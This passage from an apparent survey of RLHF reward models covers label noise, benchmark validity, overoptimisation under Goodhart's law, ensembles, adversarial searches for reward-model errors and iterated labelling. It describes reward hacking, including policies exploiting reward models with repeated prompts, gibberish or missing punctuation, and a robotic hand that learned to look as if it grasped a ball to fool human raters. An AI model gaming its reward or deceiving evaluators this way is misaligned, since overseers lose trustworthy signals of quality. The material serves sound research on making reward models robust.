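so the reward model has to separate the answers further when the verdicts are unanimous. The researchers tested it on 150 pairs, for which three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each answer. For the 106 prompts with more than one good answer, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. For prompts with one correct answer it stayed at about 0.80. With so few pairs, the gain could be due to chance, and ten verdicts from one language model may not resemble the views of ten people.

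The margin also doesn't help with the three poems. If the margins come from the true shares, they are 0.2 for both of A's comparisons and 1 for B against C, where everyone agrees. Fitting the scores with these margins widens B's lead over A from 0.31 to about 0.5.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single score with several trained reward functions, each with a weight. For every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions favouring one answer should match the share of annotators who favour it. For the poems, a function ranking them A, B, C with weight 0.6 and another ranking them B, C, A with weight 0.4 would match perfectly. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect match is computationally intractable in general, but that the number of functions needed for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$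 grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

In practice, the method adds one function at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones. On four data sets, two to four functions together predicted the share of annotators choosing each answer better than any single function that always backs one answer could. This comparison is lenient, because a function that always backs one answer has a squared error of at least 0.16 on any pair that splits 60 to 40, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can easily predict 60% for a single pair. The method also needs several annotators' verdicts on each pair, and in one of the four data sets those verdicts came from models' scores.

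The functions need not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half the annotators rank the poems A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. The annotators then split evenly on every pair. They would also do so if half ranked the poems A, C, B and half ranked them B, C, A. The pooled comparisons are identical, even though everyone's second choice is B in the first population and C in the second. Halpern and colleagues accept that no method can recover the true groups from such data, and suggest collecting rankings of more than two answers.

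A developer with several reward functions can train a policy on each and show users all the answers, let users choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. In the original poem example, picking at random would give people in the 40% group their least favourite poem 60% of the time. The single pooled model would give everyone B, their first or second choice.

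## Testing a reward model on held-out choices and benchmarks

Researchers usually test a reward model on choices kept out of its training data. The model predicts that the person picked whichever answer it scores higher, and the share of correct predictions is its held-out accuracy.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Even a perfect reward model can't reach 100% accuracy on held-out choices, because people don't always pick the answer they favour. Suppose every pair has a better answer, and each annotator independently picks it 75% of the time. A model that always identifies the better answer will match only 75% of the recorded choices. Two annotators will agree on just 62.5% of pairs, both picking the better answer 56.25% of the time and both picking the worse one 6.25% of the time. A good reward model can therefore predict an annotator's choices better than another annotator can, because it averages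 out the noise in individual judgements.

Developers don't know the 75%, but they can measure agreement by giving the same pairs to two people. If the agreement rate is $A$, the ceiling on accuracy lies between

$$A \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{2A-1}\big).$$

Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed about 73% of the time, which puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy between 73% and 84%. The upper limit applies if all pairs are equally hard, and the lower one applies if some pairs are obvious to everybody and the rest are coin flips. For Bai and colleagues' data, Wu cites an agreement rate of 63% between the researchers and their crowdworkers. If the two groups were equally reliable, the ceiling is between 63% and 75%. A reward model with 70% accuracy would therefore have room to improve on the first data set but might already be at the ceiling on the second.

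Collecting more labels for each test pair raises the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. In the 75% example, a perfect model matches the majority of three annotators 84% of the time and the majority of five 90% of the time. The majority label also hides how many annotators disagreed with it. This loses useful information when the disagreement reflects taste rather than error.

### Why accuracy can miss damaged labels

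Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, so it can stay high while the gaps between scores become badly wrong. Random errors in the training labels have this effect. Suppose each recorded choice has a probability $e$ of being the reverse of what the annotator chose. A choice probability of $p$ then becomes

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

If 90% of annotators prefer poem A and a fifth of the labels are reversed, A wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the fitted reward gap falls from 2.20 to about 1.05. But A still wins the majority, as does the preferred answer in every other pair, as long as the reversal rate $e$ is below one half. With unlimited training data, the reward model would therefore rank the answers in every pair as before, and its accuracy on clean test choices wouldn't change.

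Reversing a fifth of the labels shrinks the larger score gaps the most. The gap for a pair that splits 60 to 40 falls from 0.41 to 0.24, while the gap for a pair that splits 99 to 1 falls from 4.60 to 1.35. The second gap was 11 times the first and is now less than six times, so multiplying all the scores by a constant can't restore the original values. A policy trained on these scores would accept a serious fault in exchange for about half as many small improvements as one trained on the original scores.

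A developer who knew the error rate could correct for its effect by including it in the choice rule. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives this same formula with $e = 0.05$, because a random answer is wrong half the time.

Real data sets are limited in size, so label errors lower accuracy somewhat. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, a developer needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons to estimate a small gap as precisely as with error-free labels. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% of the labels are wrong, and about six times as many when 30% are wrong.

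### Wu's label-corruption experiment

Wu, whose study of swapped answers appears earlier, also tested how corrupted labels affect a reward model. He reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in the 160,800 training pairs of Bai and colleagues' data, and left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. He trained two networks on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. He measured accuracy and the reward margin, which is the score of the answer people chose minus the score of the one they rejected, averaged over the test pairs.

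Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller network's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Its accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% reversed, and dropped to chance at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The margin fell much faster. Wu fitted curves to the results and estimated that the margin halved with 16.3% of labels reversed for the smaller network and 32.6% for the larger one.

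The flip formula is consistent with the first of those figures, 16.3%, but not the second, 32.6%. Small gaps shrink in proportion to $1-2e$, so they halve when 25% of labels are wrong, and larger gaps halve at lower error rates (about 19% for a pair that splits 90 to 10). But the formula describes a model fitted perfectly to unlimited data, and the larger network saw each pair only once. Even with clean labels, its score gaps may have been smaller than the data implied, in which case wrong labels would have reduced them less. The estimate also depends on five corruption levels, with three training runs at each.

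Small changes in accuracy can hide larger changes in which answers the model prefers. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller network switched its preferred answer on about 11% of test pairs. Roughly 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy changed little. Two networks trained on clean data would probably differ on some pairs too. The scores also came to depend more on answer length, with the correlation between the two rising from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

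Which labels were wrong mattered a great deal. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both networks, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu argues that this is because close pairs drive most of the learning. If so, developers have a problem, because people's choices are most likely to be unstable on close pairs. But the flip formula suggests that reversing large-margin pairs should do more damage. Reversing every label changes the expected rate from 55% to 45% when 55% of people prefer an answer, but from 95% to 5% when 95% do. This conflict needs an explanation before a developer relies on the result.

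Wu also used the corrupted reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. He generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and scored the picks with the reward model trained on clean labels. The benefit of choosing among more answers shrank as corruption rose, and vanished at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks kept rising with the number of answers, which Wu describes as an illusion of optimisation. That rise would occur with any scorer, even one that assigned numbers at random, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. Ordinary testing would also catch the 50% case, since accuracy is then at chance. The intermediate levels are more worrying, but the picks were scored by another reward model trained on the same comparisons, not by people.

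### What the main benchmarks measure

To compare reward models trained on different data, researchers use shared sets of test cases called benchmarks. Held-out accuracy on a developer's own data doesn't allow this comparison. An early benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), covers chat, reasoning and safety, and pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench, and leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model scores one right answer and three wrong ones, and earns credit only if it scores the right one highest. Random guessing would earn 25% on these prompts. The table shows the paper's top reward model alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used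 as a judge.

| Domain | Prompts | What counts as a right answer | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree that it is accurate | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Mathematics | 183 | It matches the most common answer from several models, and a person has checked it | 77.6% | 89.8% |
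| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a written rubric requires | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the prompt and not a slightly different one | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally good answers, such as any colour of the rainbow | 81.2 (weighted score) | 81.1 (weighted score) |

The ties are the only domain in which the size of the gaps between scores matters. A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it does better if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers. Researchers still used the benchmark in 2026, but *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) left out the ties because they didn't suit its task of choosing one best answer from four.

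Small differences on the benchmark mean little. With 160 prompts on precise instructions, chance can move a score by about seven points either way. The overall score weights the six domains equally despite their different sizes, so one prompt in the ties domain counts for nearly as much as five in the focus domain. Some of the answers marked correct are debatable, such as refusing a user who asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. Malik and colleagues tried to limit this problem by leaving out several categories of request on which people disagree about what a model should do.

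A more basic limitation is that *RewardBench 2* tests mostly for correctness, because it treats human preferences as too subjective to serve as a target. A high score therefore gives little assurance that a reward model can judge writing with no right answer, such as poems about goldfish.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that includes both kinds of test. Its human part has 16,038 choices by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, who compared answers from 20 language models. Among the reward models tested when the benchmark came out, the best predicted 66.6% of the votes that weren't ties, and a panel of language models acting as judges predicted 68.6%. Each comparison has only one vote, so the data can't be used to estimate how often users agree or the highest accuracy a model could reach. The 31% of votes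 that the panel failed to predict could be mostly noise or mostly error. The users also wrote their own prompts, which introduces the confounding that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe.

The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following. Each prompt has 32 answers, all from the same language model, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. The team discarded most prompts on which nearly all or nearly none of the answers were right. The mistakes are ones that a language model makes unprompted, as it would during training, which is an advantage over planting errors in good answers. The benchmark measures accuracy on pairs and how often the top-scored answer is right as the number of candidates rises from one to 32.

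### Whether scores predict a better policy

Developers want a reward model that produces a good policy, but testing for this with a full training run is expensive. How well a benchmark score can replace that run depends on how they use the reward model.

The benchmark score is best at predicting how well a reward model does in best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers to questions in seven tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. This is unsurprising, since both tasks involve picking a good answer from several. The team used a fairly weak language model to write the answers because stronger ones got so many right that the choice of reward model mattered less.

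Frick and colleagues tested whether scores predict how much people like a trained policy. They took nine well-regarded reward models and used each to train a separate copy of the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The language model first wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the answer it rated highest with one picked at random, and trained the language model to prefer the first using direct preference optimisation. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside some models without this training, and collected 12,190 votes.

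Five of the nine policies scored higher than the original Llama model, and four scored slightly lower. A reward model's accuracy on the human choices best predicted its policy's rating, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest category predicted the rating slightly better than average accuracy did, possibly because a policy can exploit any weakness. Scores on the original *RewardBench* were negatively correlated with the ratings.

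This is the most direct evidence that a benchmark can predict what people will prefer, but it is limited. With nine reward models, an observed correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers chose the best of many measures. The test choices and the final votes also came from users of the same website, so a shared taste for a certain style could raise the correlation. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations with human-preference scores fell slightly and those with correctness scores didn't change. The training method used only the order of the scores, so the researchers couldn't detect any harm from distorted gaps between scores.

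Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the gaps between reward scores, and the benchmarks predict its results less well. Malik and colleagues trained the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Score on *RewardBench 2* | Policy's average after PPO | Average with best-of-16 |
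|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, trained on data that matched the policy's prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three weak ones from the Tulu family | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Two from the Tulu family, trained only on other data | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a bad policy. Among the first nine reward models, though, a 19-point difference in score made no visible difference to the policy. The three reward models with the highest scores were the best of all 17 at choosing among finished answers, but they produced the worst policies of any that scored above 49. They were also the three built on a different language model from the policy. Their policies remained worse when the team changed the KL penalty, and the other benchmarks the team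 checked, including Preference Proxy Evaluations, were no better at predicting the PPO results. The team reported the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any later decline from over-optimisation.

Training runs like these confound a reward model's accuracy with its origin and training data. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, held those constant. They trained ten reward models from the same language model and varied only the share of reversed labels. Each in turn served as the gold reward, a trusted score that stands in for what people really want, while the other nine served as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved,

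$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the policy before training, $\pi$ is the policy optimised for the copy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised for the gold reward itself. The correlation between a copy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Even in this tidy setting, reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality.

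Wen and colleagues also work out what accuracy would imply if a reward model's score were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Their equations reduce to a simple relationship. If the reward model orders a share $a$ of pairs as the gold reward does, then for every point that a policy's answers gain on the reward model, they gain

$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

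points of gold reward ($\pi$ is the number here). An accuracy of 75% means that half of the apparent gain is real, and 90% accuracy means that about nine tenths of it is. Some of the 90 combinations departed clearly from this curve, so the errors of actual reward models are not just independent noise.

In the same experiments, scoring more answers per prompt generally improved accuracy as a predictor more than adding prompts did, although this advantage shrank as the test set grew. Accuracy best predicted the result of best-of-N when the test pairs compared middling answers with poor ones, but for PPO, which pushes the policy further, comparing excellent answers with middling ones worked better.

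Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify a property that no measure of ranking can capture. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely when it scores better than the policy's other answers, so it needs visible differences among the answers that the policy actually writes. They measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, whether by the reward model's score or by the true reward, grows at least in proportion to

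$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Suppose a policy writes poems A and B equally often, and A is better. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both are perfectly accurate, but the variance of the scores is 0.25 for the first and 0.0001 for the second, so the minimum training time is almost 14 times as long with the second. Developers usually rescale scores to a standard spread, which would remove the difference in this example. Rescaling doesn't help if most of the spread comes from answers the policy rarely writes, such as gibberish, while its usual answers all score about the same.

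A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one, and the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Parts of the proof use a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, but Razin and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some of these experiments, a learned reward model produced a better policy than the true reward did, because the learned model's scores varied more. Low variance might also explain why reward models built on Llama improved a Tulu policy so little, but this is a conjecture.

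Accuracy also counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) objects that errors affect training in different ways, and that some do no harm. For example, if a reward model wrongly orders two answers that the policy will never write, the mistake lowers its accuracy but doesn't affect the policy. A fixed benchmark can't separate harmful errors from harmless ones, because which answers matter depends on the policy. Based on their own results, Malik and colleagues advise developers to start from their own language model and copy the way the highest-scoring reward model was trained, rather than download that reward model.

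## Whether a reward model stays accurate under optimisation

Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model performs on answers already collected, but optimisation changes which answers matter. When a developer keeps the highest-scoring of many answers, that answer's score is more likely than a typical answer's to be too high, because an overestimate makes an answer more likely to be chosen. Training a policy on the scores also leads it to write answers unlike those in the comparison data, and those data do little to keep the scores of such answers accurate.

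The result is overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### One rare, overrated answer

Suppose a policy writes goldfish poems whose true quality is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reward model scores nearly all of them exactly right. But one poem in a thousand just repeats the word "goldfish", and the reward model gives it a score of 10 when its true quality is −3. On random pairs of poems the model still picks the better one 99.8% of the time. Best-of-N selection gives these results:

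| Answers drawn (N) | Chance of picking the overrated poem | Average score of the pick | Average true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −3.0 |

True quality peaks at about 70 answers and then falls sharply, although the reward model never changes. A test set of 1,000 random pairs would contain about two pairs with the overrated poem, and a developer could easily attribute two errors to annotator noise.

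### Why a small average error does not guarantee a good policy

Policy regret is the gap in true reward between a policy and the best policy. Making the reward model more accurate on the starting policy's answers need not reduce it. If the overrated poem appeared once in a million answers instead of once in a thousand, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the policy with the highest possible score would still write that poem every time. Any nonzero average error, however small, can come entirely from a sufficiently rare bad answer. The argument applies whenever the starting policy seldom writes such an answer and the optimiser is strong enough to find it.

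Limiting how far the policy moves brings back a guarantee. Best-of-N can make no answer more than N times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error of the scores on the starting policy's answers, it follows that the average error on the picks is at most

$$\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon .$$

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case where the overestimate reaches this size. It puts the error on one bad answer that is rare but has a fair chance of appearing among N draws, and best-of-N picks that answer whenever it appears. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.01 allows an overestimate of 0.1 with 100 draws and of 1, the full scale, with 10,000 draws.

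The KL penalty used in RLHF also limits how far the policy moves from the original model. As in direct preference optimisation, the best policy under this penalty reweights each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 1, the goldfish policy would write the overrated poem 93% of the time. Raising $\beta$ to 3 would reduce this to less than 3%, but average true quality would rise by only about 0.25. Best-of-N can raise it by 2.0 in the same example because it uses only the order of the scores, whereas the penalised policy also depends on how extreme the score of 10 is.

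Whether the penalty protects against reward errors depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the learned reward as true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, which means roughly that larger overestimates become rarer more slowly than exponentially, some policies achieve arbitrarily high scores under the penalty with almost no gain in true value. This is possible because raising an answer's share from one in a million to 1% adds only about 0.08 nats of divergence (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), so a large enough overestimate adds far more to the score than the penalty subtracts. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, the best policy under the penalty improves on the starting policy. A developer can't tell from held-out accuracy which case applies, because accuracy doesn't measure the size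 of errors.

### The founding measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Doing this with people would have required a huge number of labels, so they replaced the human labellers with a "gold" model, Ouyang and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

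The gold score first rose and then fell. The team plotted it against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and found that two formulas fit well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. In the best-of-N formula, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ determines how quickly that rate falls as $d$ grows. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

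Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could move further before the gold score fell. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially more than training on the same data four times, which was no better than training on it once. The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because its gold score started higher, but the score peaked at nearly the same distance.

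Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall, because under the independent-noise assumption that Wen and colleagues used, a gain in score always brings some gain in gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

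In their experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping, changing how far the policy moved from its starting point but not the gold score at a given distance. The researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. Distance also can't be compared across methods, since reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N for the same improvement. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives another reason not to use distance as a general safety limit. In training without the usual KL penalty, a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimised severely, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed no immediate collapse at similar distances.

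### What later measurements add

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation well, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from written criteria. In a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score used for training climbed to 72%. In a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

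Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large collection of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, they prove that no policy can gain more than

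$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The best of $m$ normal draws exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, so a developer can at most use the data to identify the best of those. Picking the best of $N$ answers uses about $\log N$ nats of divergence, so a limit of $K$ nats allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ answers. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. To double the maximum gain, a developer would need to raise the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

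Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%. The first two are hardly distinguishable on these data, though tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root. The pattern held when realistic noise reversed a third of the labels.

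The theory explains why true reward stops rising under optimisation, but not why it then falls. The reward model in its proof is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, and optimising it never lowers true reward on average. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from reward models that make confident errors on answers their training data barely covers. The experiments also only selected or reweighted existing answers, so it is still unknown whether the formula holds for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

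### Penalising disagreement

If reward models trained on the same kind of data disagree about an answer, at least one of them is wrong. Developers can therefore train several, called an ensemble, and combine their scores cautiously. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three rules for doing this: take the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three reward models give the repeated-word poem scores of 10, −2 and −3. Under the second rule the poem scores −3, so training doesn't push the policy towards it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that taking the lowest score works as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate. None of the three rules helps if every member overestimates, for example with scores of 10, 9 and 11.

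Shared errors like these are common. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which cautious ensembles substantially reduced overoptimisation, especially when labels were noisy. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members started from the same pretrained model, but their members still shared some failures. The paper also cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, partly because all its members came from one language model.

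Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that disagreement between reward models is informative only when it is large. They trained two reward models on labels from a gold model. For a policy's ordinary answers, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05, so penalising disagreement would mostly have added noise to training. For answers from a policy trained to provoke disagreement, the correlation was −0.70.

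### Searching for errors before the policy finds them

Bukharin and colleagues therefore used disagreement to find errors. Their method trains a policy to write answers that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. They attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges compared 50 pairs for each model and confirmed that the target had scored the worse answer higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. Policies that had simply trained for too long against the same models produced such errors in only 18% to 24% of cases. One of the reward models gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation.

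The team then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as losers, paired with ordinary answers as winners, and trained new reward models. Policies could train against the new models for two to three times as many steps before their quality, as judged by language models, declined. In the tests with a gold model, the best quality the policies reached improved only slightly. The reward model's score on *RewardBench* rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark would not have shown most of the improvement. After two rounds the attack stopped working, although this shows only that the method could find no more errors. The whole process used three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF.

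In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train two policies against each other in a Stackelberg game. The Leader answers a prompt, then the Follower sees that answer and writes another. Training rewards the Follower when an ensemble disagrees about which answer is better, and rewards the Leader for low disagreement. Each of the ensemble's five members takes two answers and directly estimates the probability that people prefer the first. Unlike ordinary reward models, these models can represent circular preferences.

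The errors they want to find are adversarial triplets, each made up of a prompt $x$ and two answers $y$ and $y'$. Let $P^*$ be the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $\bar P$ the ensemble's average estimate. The triplet is $\varepsilon$-adversarial if

$$\big(P^*-\tfrac12\big)\big(\bar P-\tfrac12\big)<0 \quad\text{and}\quad \big|P^*-\tfrac12\big|>\varepsilon .$$

The first condition means the ensemble favours the wrong answer. The second excludes near-ties, where a reversal hardly matters. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.3, for example, more than 80% of people must favour one answer. Nobody can check these conditions during training because $P^*$ is unknown, so the policies train on disagreement alone.

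A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied the "true" preferences. On ordinary comparisons, the ensemble agreed with it 92% of the time in the tenth of cases where the ensemble's members disagreed least, and 59% in the tenth where they disagreed most. The researchers set a disagreement threshold that 10% of comparisons from an untrained Leader and Follower exceeded. After training, 34% exceeded it. The language model then labelled 1,600 comparisons from each pair of policies. For the trained pair, 9.6% of comparisons both exceeded the threshold and were ones the ensemble got wrong, compared with 4.4% for the untrained pair. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.3, the figures were 7.0% and 2.6%.

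These yields are per comparison generated, but human labels usually cost far more than generated text, and the search looks worse per label. The ensemble was wrong on 29.7% of the trained pair's high-disagreement comparisons. It was wrong on 34.3% of all the untrained pair's comparisons, so labelling those at random would have found more errors per label. Labelling only the untrained pair's high-disagreement comparisons would have raised the rate to roughly 44%, if about a tenth of the labelled sample exceeded the threshold as expected.

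The search could still be worthwhile if it found more damaging errors. Formenti and colleagues didn't test this, because they never retrained the ensemble on the errors they found. Bukharin and colleagues' method has an advantage because it looks for answers that the target scores highly, and training would push a policy toward those answers. High disagreement can also come from a comparison that is hard to judge. In one of the Leader and Follower's comparisons, for example, the first answer reaches the right number of packs of cutlery through nonsensical reasoning, while the second is brief and wrong.

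The experiments used small models, and all five members of the ensemble started from the same language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The members would agree on any errors they inherited from that model, and neither policy would be rewarded for finding them. The experiments also counted disagreements with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as errors, and that model may be biased.

### Fresh labels

Fresh labels on the current policy's answers, such as Christiano and colleagues collected throughout training, can correct an error that every member of an ensemble shares. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, its final gold score rises by

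$$\beta\, d\,\log k .$$

Going from one stage to two would help as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that each new reward model fails in the same way as the last, but from a new starting point.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of labelling, each with new comparisons on 1,000 prompts, using a gold model in place of people. After the first round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from the starting policy had negative gold scores. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive even at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

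Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, but using only the newest ones also gave a large improvement, so the benefit didn't come only from having more data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did little better than using the latest one. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was safest, because policies that had already overoptimised often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

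Fresh labels also have to come from someone who can recognise the error. The gold model in these experiments is right by definition, but people can be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. People labelling more of the same footage would have kept rewarding this behaviour.

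## Experiments that test the choice rule when the reward is known

Experiments with a gold model can measure how far a reward model strays from the true reward, but they involve no people, so they can't show how people choose. Knox and colleagues instead taught online workers what every event in a simple driving game was worth, then asked them to compare short stretches of play. They gave a learning algorithm the choices but not the reward, and compared the reward it recovered with the one they had taught.

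This design allows two tests. A researcher can put the true rewards into each candidate choice rule and see which rule best predicts the choices. She can also learn a reward function under each rule, compute the best policy for it, and score that policy by the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling what people want from the mistakes they make largely disappears, because the researcher has specified the reward and only has to find the rule that turns it into choices. She still has to assume that people adopted the taught reward as their aim, since a quiz can show only that they understood it.

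### Judging a segment by its rewards or by its decisions

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge a segment, a short stretch of behaviour, by its partial return,

$$\text{partial return}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. Knox and colleagues proposed that people look instead at how far the decisions in the segment fall short of the best ones. They call this the segment's regret:

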